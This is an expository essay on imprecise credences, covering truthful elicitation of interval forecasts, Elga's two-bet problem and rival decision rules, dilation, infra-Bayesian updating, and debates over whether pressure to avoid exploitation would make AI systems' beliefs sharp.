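Scores can also encourage forecasters to report what they believe. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, study this use with machine learning in mind and begin with a further impossibility result. They call a score proper if the honest report has at least as good an expected score as any other report under every probability function in the forecaster's credal set. Suppose a forecaster's credal set for rain covers the whole range from 0 to 1. It includes certainty that it will rain and certainty that it will not, so the honest report, [0, 1], must score at least as well as every other report whether or not it rains. A forecaster with a sharp credence of 0.6 can then never do better by reporting 0.6 than by reporting [0, 1], so no score can make honesty strictly best for both forecasters. The theorem also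 implies that a proper score must be constant, which makes it useless as an incentive.

Which report a forecaster should expect to do best depends on which function in its credal set it uses. Singh and colleagues resolve this by having the user of the forecast announce a rule for turning a credal set into a decision, such as averaging its members or preparing for the worst of them. The forecaster then receives a fixed fee plus a share of what the user gains. If the forecaster judges its prospects by the same rule, it never does better by lying, but it may do equally well, because different reports can lead to the same decision. For example, if the user always takes the midpoint, the reports [0.5, 0.7], [0.4, 0.8] and 0.6 all earn the same amount.

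Their solution is to randomize. The user announces only the probabilities with which they will choose among different ways of weighting the members, then chooses after receiving the report. Suppose the forecaster's interval for rain is [0.5, 0.7]. The user picks a random point in the reported interval, say a quarter of the way up, and applies the Brier score to the credence there. The forecaster calculates its expected penalty using the credence a quarter of the way up its own interval. If it reported honestly, the two credences are the same, which minimizes the expected penalty because the Brier score is strictly proper. If it reported 0.6 instead, its expected penalty is higher by the squared difference between the two credences, which averages about 0.0033 over all the points the user might pick. Any other interval would also differ from the forecaster's own at some points, so only the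 honest report minimizes the average expected penalty.

This avoids the impossibility results because the score no longer depends only on the report and the outcome. Singh and colleagues contrast their rule with one by Christian Fröhlich and Robert Williamson (2024), who assume a user that prepares for the worst case. Under that rule, honesty is never worse than lying, but not always better. Fröhlich and Williamson also found that good scores and good calibration do not always go together for imprecise forecasts, as they do for sharp ones.

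The randomized rule is of limited use in the dispute about rationality because it gives forecasters no reason to switch between sharp and imprecise beliefs. Each time the user picks a point, both the report and the forecaster's own beliefs reduce to a single probability, using weights that the user supplies. A forecaster who already has the interval [0.5, 0.7] therefore has a reason to report it accurately, and a forecaster with a sharp 0.6 has an equally good reason to report 0.6.

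## Choosing and betting with imprecise credences

Suppose an agent keeps the interval [0.1, 0.8] for H, the proposition that the next object out of the stranger's bag will be toothpaste. Separate buying and selling prices protect it from a Dutch book, and the accuracy arguments have not clearly ruled the interval out. But the agent still has to make decisions, and different options may have the highest expected utility under different functions in its credal set. Carr compares these functions to members of a committee, and says the agent must take an action if every member votes for it. Defenders of imprecise credences disagree about what rationality requires when the vote is split. Elga argues that they have no good answer, and concludes that perfectly rational agents always have sharp credences.

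### Elga's two bets

Elga imagines an agent that cares only about money and values each dollar equally. The agent knows that it will receive two offers in quick succession and that its opinion of H will not change between them.

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if H is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if H is false.

Accepting both bets gains the agent $5 whether or not H is true, while refusing both gains nothing. The agent knows this before the first offer. Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational agent will accept at least one of the bets. It need not accept both, since an agent almost certain of H would expect to do better with Bet B alone.

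An agent with a sharp credence will always accept at least one of the bets if it maximizes expected utility. If its credence in H is x, Bet A has an expected gain of 15(1 − x) − 10x = 15 − 25x, which is positive when x is below 0.6. Bet B has an expected gain of 25x − 10, which is positive when x is above 0.4. Every value of x is below 0.6 or above 0.4, so at least one bet has a positive expected gain.

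For the agent with the interval [0.1, 0.8], the expected gain from Bet A runs from −$5 to $12.50, and the expected gain from Bet B runs from −$7.50 to $10. Each bet therefore has a positive expected gain under some functions in the credal set and a negative one under others. If the agent is free to choose in such cases, it may refuse Bet A and then refuse Bet B.

Turning down both bets is milder than accepting a Dutch book because the agent ends up with as much money as it started with. Carr also notes that giving up a sure gain is a sign of imprecise credences only if agents with sharp credences maximize expected utility. An agent with a sharp credence of 0.5 that refused every bet it could lose would also turn down both. Elga's problem is therefore about combinations of beliefs and decision rules.

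### Three decision rules

Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, compares several rules for choosing with a credal set. Three of them matter most here:

- E-admissibility, which the philosopher Isaac Levi advocated, permits an option if at least one function in the set gives it an expected utility as high as that of any alternative.
- Maximality permits an option unless some single alternative has a higher expected utility on every function in the set.
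- Maximin expected utility looks at each option's lowest expected utility across the set, and permits only the options for which this is highest.

Maximality is more permissive than E-admissibility. Suppose the agent may take Bet A, Bet B or neither, but not both. On every credence function in the agent's set, at least one bet has an expected gain of $2.50 or more, so E-admissibility forbids refusing both. Maximality permits refusing both, because neither bet is better than refusing on every function. Maximin requires it, because each bet's lowest expected gain across the set is negative.

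In Elga's problem the agent may take both bets, which gives it four possible plans:

| Plan | Lowest expected gain | Highest expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Accept both | $5 | $5 |
| Accept only Bet A | −$5 | $12.50 |
| Accept only Bet B | −$7.50 | $10 |
| Refuse both | $0 | $0 |

If the agent chooses one of these plans at the outset, all three rules forbid refusing both bets. Accepting both has an expected value $5 higher than refusing both on every function, so maximality and the stricter E-admissibility exclude refusing both. They permit any of the other three plans. Maximin requires the agent to accept both.

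The verdicts change if the agent applies the same rules to each bet separately. Under maximin, the agent then refuses both Bet A, whose worst case is −$5, and Bet B, whose worst case is −$7.50. Maximality and E-admissibility permit it to refuse Bet A and then Bet B. Accepting both bets dominates refusing both, but this doesn't rule out these refusals because, as Chandler points out, the agent never faces a choice between those two plans. By the time it decides about Bet B, it has already decided about Bet A.

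### The rules Elga rejects

Elga rejects permissive rules such as E-admissibility because they allow the agent to refuse both bets. He admits that he has no further argument that refusing both is irrational, and asks readers to imagine the case vividly and agree. Levi accepted this consequence of his rule because he saw no obligation to follow the same probability function in two separate decisions.

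A stricter rule would have the agent bet according to the midpoint of its interval, which is 0.45 for H. Its price for a ticket that pays $100 if H is true would then be exactly $45. Elga objects that if the evidence is too thin to support an exact credence, it is just as strange for it to support an exact price. He originally thought that agents who followed the midpoint rule would at least bet as if they had sharp credences. Elga (2012) concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that they might not, and credits Sarah Moss with the correction. For example, if the agent has the interval [0, 1] for each side of the four-sided die of unknown bias, the midpoint rule values a $1 ticket on each side at 50 cents, so the agent would pay $2 for four tickets that together pay $1.

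Elga then considers three ways of linking the agent's choices. According to the narrowing proposal, an agent that refuses Bet A discards the functions on which refusing was a mistake. Its interval shrinks to [0.6, 0.8], and Bet B now has an expected gain of at least $5, so the agent must accept it. But this would require the agent to change its opinion without new evidence. Someone unsure about rain might reasonably wear either an uncomfortable poncho or a suede jacket that water would ruin. Under this proposal, choosing the poncho should make them more confident of rain, although their choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather.

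The planning proposal does not change the agent's beliefs, but it requires an agent that refuses Bet A to form a plan to accept Bet B and then carry it out. Under the sequence proposal, each refusal is permissible, but refusing both bets in sequence is irrational.

Elga objects to both the planning and sequence proposals with the example of Sally, who cares only about money and has a very imprecise credence in the proposition at stake. In one situation, she has already refused Bet A and is now considering Bet B. In the other, she is offered only Bet B. Her beliefs are the same in both situations, and so are the monetary consequences of accepting or refusing Bet B. Elga concludes that rationality must make the same demands on her in both, but the two proposals fault her for refusing Bet B only if she has already refused Bet A.

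This is a good objection if a past choice can matter only through its effects on the outcomes that remain. Defenders of planning reject that assumption, but there is also a reply that accepts it, which Elga initially missed.

### Maximin with foresight

Elga originally wrote that maximin could permit an agent to refuse both bets. He retracts this in the errata, crediting the statistician Teddy Seidenfeld and a paper by Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich. The agent knows that a second bet is coming and that it will use maximin to decide whether to take it, so it can work backwards from that choice to decide on the first bet.

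Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, works through the calculation for the interval [0.1, 0.8]. If the agent has accepted Bet A, accepting Bet B guarantees $5, while refusing it has a worst case of −$5, so the agent will accept. If the agent has refused Bet A, accepting Bet B has a worst case of −$7.50, while refusing it has a worst case of $0, so the agent will refuse. Its first decision is therefore between accepting both bets and refusing both, so it accepts Bet A, then Bet B, and gains $5.

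The comparison between Sally's two situations doesn't undermine this solution. An agent that follows maximin refuses Bet B whether it has already refused Bet A or never heard of it. It avoids the bad sequence, refusing both bets, by accepting Bet A. It does treat Bet A differently depending on whether Bet B will follow, but the availability of Bet B affects how much money it can expect to end up with.

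Chandler proves that the solution works for any interval. Let a be the lowest value for H. If a is above 0.4, Bet B has a positive expected gain on every function, so an agent that refused Bet A would accept Bet B. If a is 0.4 or less, Bet B has no positive expected gain on the function that gives H the value a, so the worst case of refusing Bet A is at most $0. The worst case of accepting Bet A is at least $5, because the agent can then accept Bet B too, and will decline it only if declining has a worst case above $5. The agent therefore accepts Bet A. The proof assumes that the agent is certain that it will remember its first choice, keep the same beliefs about H and choose rationally the second time.

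Even an agent with foresight may refuse both bets under the permissive rules, because those rules leave its response to Bet B open and so don't let it predict that response. Suppose the agent thinks it has an even chance of accepting Bet B, whatever it does about Bet A. On the function that gives H 0.8, accepting Bet A has an expected gain of 0.5 × $5 + 0.5 × (−$5) = $0. Refusing Bet A has an expected gain of 0.5 × $10 = $5, because the agent might still accept Bet B. E-admissibility therefore permits the agent to refuse Bet A. It also permits the agent to refuse Bet B when that is offered, because refusing is the better choice on the function that gives H 0.1. Chandler's own proof shows that E-admissibility, and therefore maximality, can allow both refusals even when the agent is certain it will be rational.

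Mahtani argues that agents with imprecise credences usually can't rely on predicting their own later choices, because unstable betting is characteristic of such credences. For example, someone might buy a ticket on H at 50 cents and another at 51 cents, learn that the betting slips have blown away, and refuse both prices five minutes later. If they decide on a whim, they can't work out at the first offer how they will respond to the second. Mahtani therefore wants a rule that allows this instability but still forbids refusing both of Elga's bets. Maximin doesn't meet this requirement, but the planning and sequence proposals may, if they apply only to connected choices like Elga's and not to every pair of decisions.

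This describes many people well, but it is less convincing about ideal agents. An agent could have the interval [0.1, 0.8] because of its evidence and still follow maximin with the same buying and selling prices every time. Elga's complaint about exact prices applies to some extent, since maximin turns the endpoints of the interval into exact limits. But the agent still has a wide range of prices at which it will neither buy nor sell, a range that the midpoint rule would eliminate.

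### Changing one's mind between the bets

Other replies question whether refusing both bets is irrational. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that an agent with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. They think an agent should make the best decision it can at the time, and that comparing completed sequences afterwards gives it no guidance. That would be a good defence of an agent surprised by the second offer, but Elga's agent knows about both offers from the start and can foresee how it might miss the $5.

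Lennertz (2022), in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, notes that Bradley and Steele construct similar problems for agents with imprecise values but precise beliefs. Someone who can't rank two careers might turn down a trade from the first to the second, and later turn down a trade back on better terms. If such a person need not be irrational, it is harder to blame imprecise credences for the same pattern.

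Moss makes a related argument with a case about an elderly mother who must move in with one of two siblings. The sibling who lives nearby first concludes that their mother would be happiest staying near them, so they refuse to swap five local bus tickets for 5,000 frequent flyer miles. The next morning, without new evidence, they lean the other way and refuse to swap 5,000 miles for six bus tickets. Making both trades would have gained them a bus ticket. Moss thinks they changed their mind about a hard question, as rational people sometimes do.

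On Moss's account, an agent with imprecise credences "identifies with" one function in its credal set when it acts, and maximizes expected utility according to that function. It may later identify with another. But people rarely change their minds in the few seconds between Elga's two offers, and an agent that identifies with the same function throughout will accept at least one bet. Refusing both is therefore usually irrational on this account.

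Lennertz objects that without an account of what identifying with a credence is, Moss's rule could amount to the permissive rule, which allows any function at any time. Lennertz proposes that to identify with a credence of 0.45 in H is to accept, for the purpose of deciding, that H has a probability of 0.45. To accept a claim in this sense is to take it for granted in one's reasoning, as a lawyer may accept that a client is innocent without believing it. People can accept claims for practical reasons and accept different ones in different contexts, but someone who switched constantly would defeat the purpose of accepting anything. Lennertz's proposal also distinguishes Moss's account from the narrowing proposal, because the agent's credence stays at [0.1, 0.8] while it acts on 0.45.

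Bradley (2019), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, argues that solutions of this kind forbid too much. The counterexample adapts a famous problem by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent makes two choices between bets that pay one unit of utility:

1. On the first draw, it may bet on red or on blue.
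2. On the second draw, after someone has replaced the first marble, it may bet on "not blue" or on "not red".

The agent makes both choices before seeing either draw. Many people prefer red to blue in the first choice and "not red" to "not blue" in the second, because they know the chances of red and "not red". No single probability function supports both preferences, since the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse.

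Maximin requires the popular choices because the worst-case expected utilities are 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "not red" and 1/3 for "not blue". An agent that identifies with a single probability function for both choices cannot have both preferences. At best, it could identify with a function that makes red and blue equally probable, and break the ties in favor of the popular bets. Bradley replies that a slightly larger prize for blue would then change the agent's choice, whereas people who dislike unknown chances may still prefer red.

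Bradley raises the same objection against two other theories. Under Rohan Sud's rule, an agent must avoid a first step that could lead to a sequence no function in its set recommends, so it must accept Bet A. Susanna Rinard holds that it is indeterminate whether the agent may refuse Bet A, and likewise for Bet B, but that the agent definitely may not refuse both. Like Moss's theory, both rule out refusing both bets because no single function supports doing so, and they therefore rule out the popular urn choices too.

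A defender of these theories could answer that the urn preferences are irrational. But Bradley notes that such preferences are one of the usual reasons for believing in imprecise credences, so this answer weakens the case for imprecise credences. That is less of a problem for someone who adopted them because of the evidence about the stranger's bag, since that person can think the evidence leaves H's probability open without thinking that a rational agent should avoid unknown chances.

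### Resolute choice

The planning proposal belongs to a wider theory called resolute choice, which Edward McClennen and David Gauthier defended. A resolute agent chooses a plan and carries it out, even if it would choose differently if it considered a later step by itself. In Elga's problem, it could plan to accept both bets, only Bet A, or only Bet B. It would not refuse both under any of the three decision rules, because it would apply the rule to whole plans.

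Elga compares a requirement not to break plans to a requirement not to break mirrors. Sally would have a reason to keep plans if she disliked breaking them, but by assumption she cares only about money. If Sally has refused Bet A and no longer sees anything in favour of accepting Bet B, an earlier plan to accept it seems a poor reason to do so. Michael Bratman developed a similar objection, modelled on the complaint that following a rule when it does no good is rule worship.

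Defenders of resolute choice answer that people who keep their plans do better by their own standards than people who don't. Sally wants money, and a disposition to keep plans would prevent her from missing a sure $5. The two sides disagree about whether the benefits of a disposition make each act it produces rational. Elga evaluates Sally's second choice separately, while McClennen and Gauthier evaluate the way of choosing that produced it.

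Chandler adds that an agent may be unable to bind itself to a plan, as resolute choice requires, and that rationality cannot require it to have options it lacks. An agent that can commit itself, or whose design makes it carry out its plans, can use resolute choice to avoid the bad sequence without giving up its interval. Maximin with foresight also avoids the bad sequence in Elga's bets, and it needs no commitment, but it causes problems when an agent receives information between its choices.

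### Dilation

New evidence can make an imprecise agent's beliefs less precise. Statisticians call this dilation, and the philosopher Roger White used it in a 2010 paper to argue against imprecise credences.

We can adapt White's case to the stranger's bag. The stranger knows what the next object is and has a fair coin. He writes the true label, "toothpaste" or "not toothpaste", on the heads side and the false one on the tails side, then covers the original markings so that nobody can tell heads from tails. He tosses the coin. Before seeing how it landed, the agent has a sharp credence of 0.5 in heads and the interval [0.1, 0.8] for H.

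Suppose the coin lands with "toothpaste" facing up. That label is on the heads side only if H is true, so the coin landed heads if and only if H is true. For a function that gives H the value x, the probability of "toothpaste" and heads was 0.5x, and the probability of "toothpaste" and tails was 0.5(1 − x). Conditionalizing on the label therefore gives heads a probability of

0.5x / [0.5x + 0.5(1 − x)] = x.

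The agent's credence in heads has gone from exactly 0.5 to the interval [0.1, 0.8]. If the agent had seen the other label, the coin would have landed heads if and only if H was false, and its credence in heads would have become [0.2, 0.9]. The agent knew before looking that its credence in heads would become much less precise whichever label it saw.

White finds this absurd, since the agent knows the coin is fair and the label seems to give it no useful information about how the coin landed. The natural defence is that the agent has learned that heads and H are either both true or both false, so it must have the same attitude to both. Either label was equally likely whether or not H was true, so the toss is no evidence about H, and the agent has no reason to move H to 0.5. Its attitude to heads must therefore change to match its attitude to H. Joyce, among others, defends dilation as a proper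 response to such evidence.

An agent with sharp credences also changes its credence in heads in this case. If its credence in H is 0.45, its credence in heads falls to 0.45 after one label and rises to 0.55 after the other. The two labels are equally likely, so the agent expects its credence to stay at 0.5 on average. The same is true of each function in the imprecise agent's credal set. The odd result comes from looking at the whole interval, which widens after either label because the functions move in different directions. Dilation is surprising, but it does not show that the agent has misused its evidence. The more serious objection concerns how dilation affects the agent's choices.

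### Paying to avoid information

Suppose the agent can bet on heads, winning $15 if the coin landed heads and losing $10 if it landed tails. Before the agent looks at the label, every function gives the bet an expected gain of 0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 10 = $2.50, so the agent would accept. The bet's worst-case expected gain is 0.1 × 15 − 0.9 × 10 = −$7.50 after the agent sees "toothpaste", and 0.2 × 15 − 0.8 × 10 = −$5 after it sees "not toothpaste". An agent that follows maximin will therefore refuse the bet after seeing either label.

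If the agent foresees this, it values looking at the label at $0 and not looking at $2.50, so it should be willing to pay any amount below $2.50 not to look. Elga raises this general objection to maximin in the errata and credits Seidenfeld with the first proof that the rule can require an agent to pay to avoid relevant information.

This never happens to an agent with sharp credences that conditionalizes and maximizes expected utility, provided looking is free and does not affect the outcomes. At worst, the information leaves its decision unchanged, and sometimes it helps. For example, an agent with a credence of 0.1 in H would refuse the bet after "toothpaste" and accept it after "not toothpaste", when the bet has an expected gain of $12.50. Looking first therefore has an expected gain of $6.25, compared with $2.50 for betting without looking.

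Paying is a mistake by the imprecise agent's own standards. If it pays $1 not to look and then bets, it ends up $1 poorer than if it had looked and made the same bet, however the coin landed. In Elga's problem, foresight kept the agent from choosing a dominated plan, but here it leads the agent to choose one.

Permissive rules such as maximality and E-admissibility only partly avoid the problem. After looking, the agent may either accept the bet or refuse it. If it expects to accept half the time, whichever label it sees, then looking is worth $1.25 on every function, and the agent should pay up to $1.25 not to look. It avoids this only if it can rely on itself to accept the bet.

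An agent that chooses a whole plan in advance has no incentive to pay to avoid information. It can plan to look and then bet regardless of the label. This plan costs nothing and has an expected gain of $2.50 on every probability function. More generally, free information can only add to the available plans, since the agent can always plan to ignore it. So whether an imprecise agent would pay to avoid information depends on whether it can be trusted to carry out its plan after looking.

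### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, builds this kind of consistency into how an agent updates its beliefs. They designed the theory for learning agents whose environment is too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe completely. Each hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions that specifies some features of the environment and leaves others open. The agent chooses the policy, or complete plan of action, with the highest worst-case expected utility. In Elga's problem, it would accept both bets.

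Kosoy claims that such an agent is dynamically consistent, meaning that it will not come to prefer a different policy after making an observation. Conditionalizing each distribution separately does not guarantee this, as the coin bet shows. An infra-Bayesian agent therefore pairs each distribution with a number, the expected utility from the possibilities that its observation has ruled out. It adds this number to the expected utility under that distribution and compares its options by their lowest total across the distributions.

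In the coin case, suppose the agent's policy is to look and then bet whatever the label, and it sees "toothpaste". Take a distribution that gives H the value x. Measured from before the toss, betting after this label contributes 15 × 0.5x − 10 × 0.5(1 − x) = 12.5x − 5 to the expected gain. Betting after the other label would have contributed 7.5 − 12.5x. The agent keeps the second amount in its calculation:

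| Choice after seeing "toothpaste" | Total expected gain | Worst case for x from 0.1 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Bet | (12.5x − 5) + (7.5 − 12.5x) = 2.5 | $2.50 |
| Refuse | 0 + (7.5 − 12.5x) | −$2.50 |

The agent therefore bets, as it had planned. The full rule also rescales the totals, but this does not affect which option is best. A high probability for H makes the bet better after "toothpaste" and worse after "not toothpaste". These effects offset each other, so betting in both cases protects the agent against its uncertainty about H. If the agent left the other label out of the calculation, it would count only the risk of betting after the label it saw.

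The agent's choice now depends on a possibility it knows did not happen. If its policy had been to refuse the bet after "not toothpaste", it would have had nothing to balance the risk, and it would also have refused after "toothpaste". Elga's complaint about Sally applies again, since the rule may require two agents with the same evidence and monetary prospects to choose differently. Someone who accepts resolute choice will not mind this, because the rule lets the agent carry out the plan it preferred at the start.

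The rule also makes it harder to separate what the agent believes from what it wants. Under ordinary conditionalization, an agent's new credal set depends only on its old one and the evidence. An infra-Bayesian update also depends on the utilities of outcomes the evidence has ruled out and on the policy the agent would have followed in those cases. The result can guide the agent's actions, but it no longer represents only how probable the agent takes things to be.

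## Whether pressure to avoid exploitation would make AI beliefs sharp

An agent with imprecise credences can avoid dominated plans by choosing a whole plan and carrying it out, but an AI system might not work that way. If developers and competitors keep eliminating whatever makes a system lose money, giving it sharp credences might be the easiest fix. The best-known forecast of this kind comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote both of the Arbital essays that the prediction about AI is based on.

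### What the forecast claims about probabilities

Yudkowsky's reasoning has four steps:

1. Incoherent beliefs or preferences correspond to behaviour that is plainly worse than some alternative.
2. Strong, general optimization removes such behaviour when a better alternative is cheap to compute.
3. Humans will therefore be unable to predict any particular incoherence in a highly optimized agent.
4. So they should reason about the agent as if it were coherent.

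To illustrate the first step, he imagines an agent that prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. It pays $50 for each of three taxi rides and ends up where it started, $150 poorer. The second step does not require anyone to care about rationality as such, because the agent or its programmers might notice the wasted money, or training might reinforce thriftier behaviour.

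In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky applies the first step to an agent that gives heads a probability of 0.6 and tails 0.7. Someone offers it 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails, in exchange for one apple. The agent values the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so it trades one apple for a guaranteed 0.8. If its probabilities summed to 0.9 instead, it would refuse to trade one apple for a guaranteed 1.1, because it would value the 1.1 apples at only 0.99.

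An agent whose credence in heads is the interval [0.4, 0.7] avoids both mistakes, because every function in its credal set gives the first offer a value of 0.8 apples and the second a value of 1.1. The examples are therefore an argument against incoherence but not against imprecision.

Yudkowsky introduces sharpness in his discussion of Dutch books by asking the reader to imagine a market-maker who buys and sells tickets on an event at one price. De Finetti made the same assumption. Yudkowsky grants that this would be unwise in real life, because a customer who chooses which side to take may know something the market-maker doesn't. He treats the single price as shorthand for a longer argument, and describes his demonstrations as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist rather than as proofs.

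Neither essay contains a separate argument that beliefs must be exact. Yudkowsky also allows that an advanced agent might keep a harmless incoherence, because removing it would not be worth even a little computing power. An imprecise agent that reliably avoids dominated plans would fit that exception, if imprecision counts as incoherence. The strong prediction about exact credences therefore needs a theorem showing that anything other than expected utility maximization with a single probability function leads to dominated choices.

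### Is there a theorem of the required form?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that no such theorem exists. He goes through the results that writers on AI usually cite:

| Result | What it establishes | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | An agent is representable as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms | It takes probabilities as given and does not mention dominated strategies |
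| Savage's theorem | A similar result that derives the probabilities from preferences | It assumes the axioms and does not mention dominated strategies |
| Dutch book theorem | Incoherent credences expose an agent to a sure loss | It constrains credences but not preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | It concerns neither preferences nor losses |
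| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probability distribution that rules nothing out | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

The complete class theorem comes closest, and Yudkowsky calls it the real argument behind his examples. Its weak point is completeness, the axiom that for any two options an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent with imprecise credences usually violates it. Suppose the agent has the interval [0.1, 0.8] for H, the proposition about the toothpaste, and must choose between 50 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if H is true. It prefers neither. If it were indifferent, it would prefer 51 cents to the ticket, but it has no preference between those either, so it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

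A theorem that assumes completeness therefore can't show that imprecise agents choose dominated strategies. Someone would first have to show that preferential gaps lead to losses. The usual attempt is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off by its own standards. For example, an agent with 50 cents may swap the money for the ticket, since it doesn't prefer the money. It may then swap the ticket for 49 cents, since it doesn't prefer the ticket, and end up with a cent less than it started with.

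Thornley answers that the agent's preferences don't require it to make both swaps. It can follow a policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After swapping 50 cents for the ticket, it would refuse to swap the ticket for 49 cents.

He also shows that the policy never makes the agent act against a preference, provided its strict preferences are transitive and it knows what trades are coming. Suppose the agent can take A now or go on to choose between B and C. If it goes on, it must expect that at least one of B and C is no worse than A. If B is worse than A, the policy requires C. This would conflict with the agent's preferences only if C were worse than B. But then C would be worse than A too, and the agent would not have gone on.

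### Replies to Thornley

Several commenters objected to the title of *There are no coherence theorems*. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied with a short theorem of his own. If an agent names the sum it would pay to move between any two possible worlds, and nobody can money-pump it, then its preferences cannot be cyclic. Shah pointed out that this assumes completeness, because the agent has to name a sum for every pair. By the end of the exchange, he and Thornley agreed that an agent with complete preferences that avoids dominated strategies must be representable as maximizing expected utility. They still disagreed about whether earlier writers were wrong to leave out the completeness condition.

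The dispute over sharpness is entirely about whether to assume completeness. A sharp credence lets an agent compare the ticket with every sum of money, while an imprecise credence leaves some of these comparisons undetermined. Assuming completeness therefore excludes most imprecise agents from the start.

Johan Gustafsson, who wrote a book on money pumps, objected that Thornley's policy is a form of resolute choice. His objection resembles Elga's about Sally, since the 50 cents is already gone when the agent chooses between the ticket and 49 cents. Thornley replied that this would be a good objection to a claim about what rationality requires, but that he is discussing what advanced AI systems will do. They might follow the policy because it protects them, whether or not philosophers can justify each step. This reply seems right, and it weakens the forecast considerably, but it gives no reason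 to expect that AI systems will adopt the policy rather than the other repair.

One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* argued that an agent can also be dominated by passing up free money. This objection has some merit against a simpler policy from John Wentworth, under which an agent trades only for something it strictly prefers. If someone offers Wentworth's agent the ticket for the 50 cents, and then 51 cents for the ticket, the agent refuses the first swap because it doesn't strictly prefer the ticket, and so misses a free cent. Refusing both of Elga's bets is the same kind of mistake. An agent that chooses between whole plans avoids both mistakes.

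Another objection is that only outward behaviour matters. The commenter Charlie Steiner observed that an agent following Thornley's policy would gradually come to look as if it has complete preferences. If the agent turns down an offer of 50 cents for the ticket, it can no longer accept less, so it acts as if its interval for H were [0.5, 0.8]. If it later turns down 65 cents, it acts as if the interval were [0.65, 0.8]. After enough offers, an observer might be unable to distinguish it from an agent with a sharp credence.

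Thornley accepts that this could happen, but says it might take a very long time or never happen. In reply to a different objection, he also restricted the policy to cases where the agent has resolved no uncertainty since its earlier choice. Under this restriction, the agent's past refusals no longer constrain it once it gets new evidence about H, and the narrowing starts again. Any number the agent did settle on would depend on the order of the offers, so it would be a poor guide to what the agent believed about toothpaste.

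A commenter pointed to work by the economist Truman Bewley, who dropped completeness but kept the other standard axioms. He showed that an agent satisfying them behaves as if it had a set of probability functions (a credal set), and prefers one option to another only when that option has higher expected utility under every function in the set. Pressure that enforced every axiom except completeness would thus produce an agent with a credal set.

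### Would optimization remove every exploitable pattern?

Even if every departure from expected utility were exploitable, AI systems might remain exploitable. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) examines this step and the rest of the argument. Unlike Thornley, he suspects that an exploitability argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model an AI system's behaviour, though he does not develop the point. He thinks the wider argument fails elsewhere.

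One failure concerns continuity, another of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Bales imagines an AI system that regards the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. It would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of that outcome, and the same to avoid a 1% or 0.01% risk. Each payment removes a risk, so the system never suffers a guaranteed loss, though its choices may look foolish. It can compare all its options, yet an ordinary utility function can't represent its preferences. This suggests that even the statement Shah and Thornley agreed on needs a further condition.

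Bales accepts that developers will work hard to make AI systems competent, and that this will probably make the systems less exploitable. He doubts that it will make them fully immune to exploitation, and compares them to company boards. Suppose two of three directors prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. The board's majority preferences are then circular, even if each director's preferences are consistent. Boards face fierce competition and still decide by majority vote, presumably because the exploitable pattern rarely does them much harm or because voting has other advantages.

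Immunity to exploitation also has drawbacks. Making preferences fit the axioms takes effort that could go into other improvements, such as a better understanding of financial markets. An AI system that designs its own successor also may not want the successor to be coherent. If the system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, a coherent successor has to lack one of these preferences. A successor that prefers A to C, for example, might pay to get A instead of C, which the first system considers worse.

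Sharpness has a similar drawback. An agent whose evidence supports only the interval [0.1, 0.8] would have to adopt a single probability it has no grounds for. It might not think this worthwhile if its planning already keeps it from losing money.

Bales accepts a weaker claim, that concern about exploitation will push AI systems towards behaving like agents that cannot be exploited. He expects this especially in situations the systems are likely to meet, and even more so where exploitation is a serious risk. Yudkowsky's forecast is close to this, because he predicts only that humans won't be able to point to a violation in advance. In the comments on *There are no coherence theorems*, the researcher Lauro Langosco says the standard prediction is that AI systems will be coherent enough in practice that, for example, nobody can rely on their incoherence to shut them down.

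### Who would place the bets?

To exploit an AI system, a bookie has to find out which of its beliefs or preferences are exploitable, want to take advantage of them, and be able to offer the right trades. Bales gives the example of an AI system whose preferences about a rare mineral can be exploited only by someone who has some of it. An adversary with access to a system's code might find such weaknesses more easily than it could in a human. But real exploiters seldom use money pumps. They lie, threaten, or use superior information, and coherent credences don't protect against any of these. For example, a fraudster could persuade a system with coherent credences that a worthless share is valuable.

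An agent can also incur losses without anyone exploiting it. An agent with circular preferences about cities might waste money on taxis simply because taxis are available. Experience would tend to correct such mistakes, because they recur and the agent can see what they cost. It is harder to see what would correct an imprecise credence about a question that never affects a decision.

Financial markets are the most plausible source of steady pressure, because they contain many skilled traders looking for mispriced bets. The commenter MichaelStJules asked whether a system that learned to avoid exploitation there would need to apply what it learned to all its preferences. It might, if a general habit were simpler to learn than one specific to markets. But market-makers protect themselves by quoting two prices, selling for more than they pay, for the reason Yudkowsky gave. An agent with a sharp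 credence can do this as a precaution against better-informed customers, and an agent with an imprecise credence does it because its credence is an interval. Other traders can't make a sure profit from either agent.

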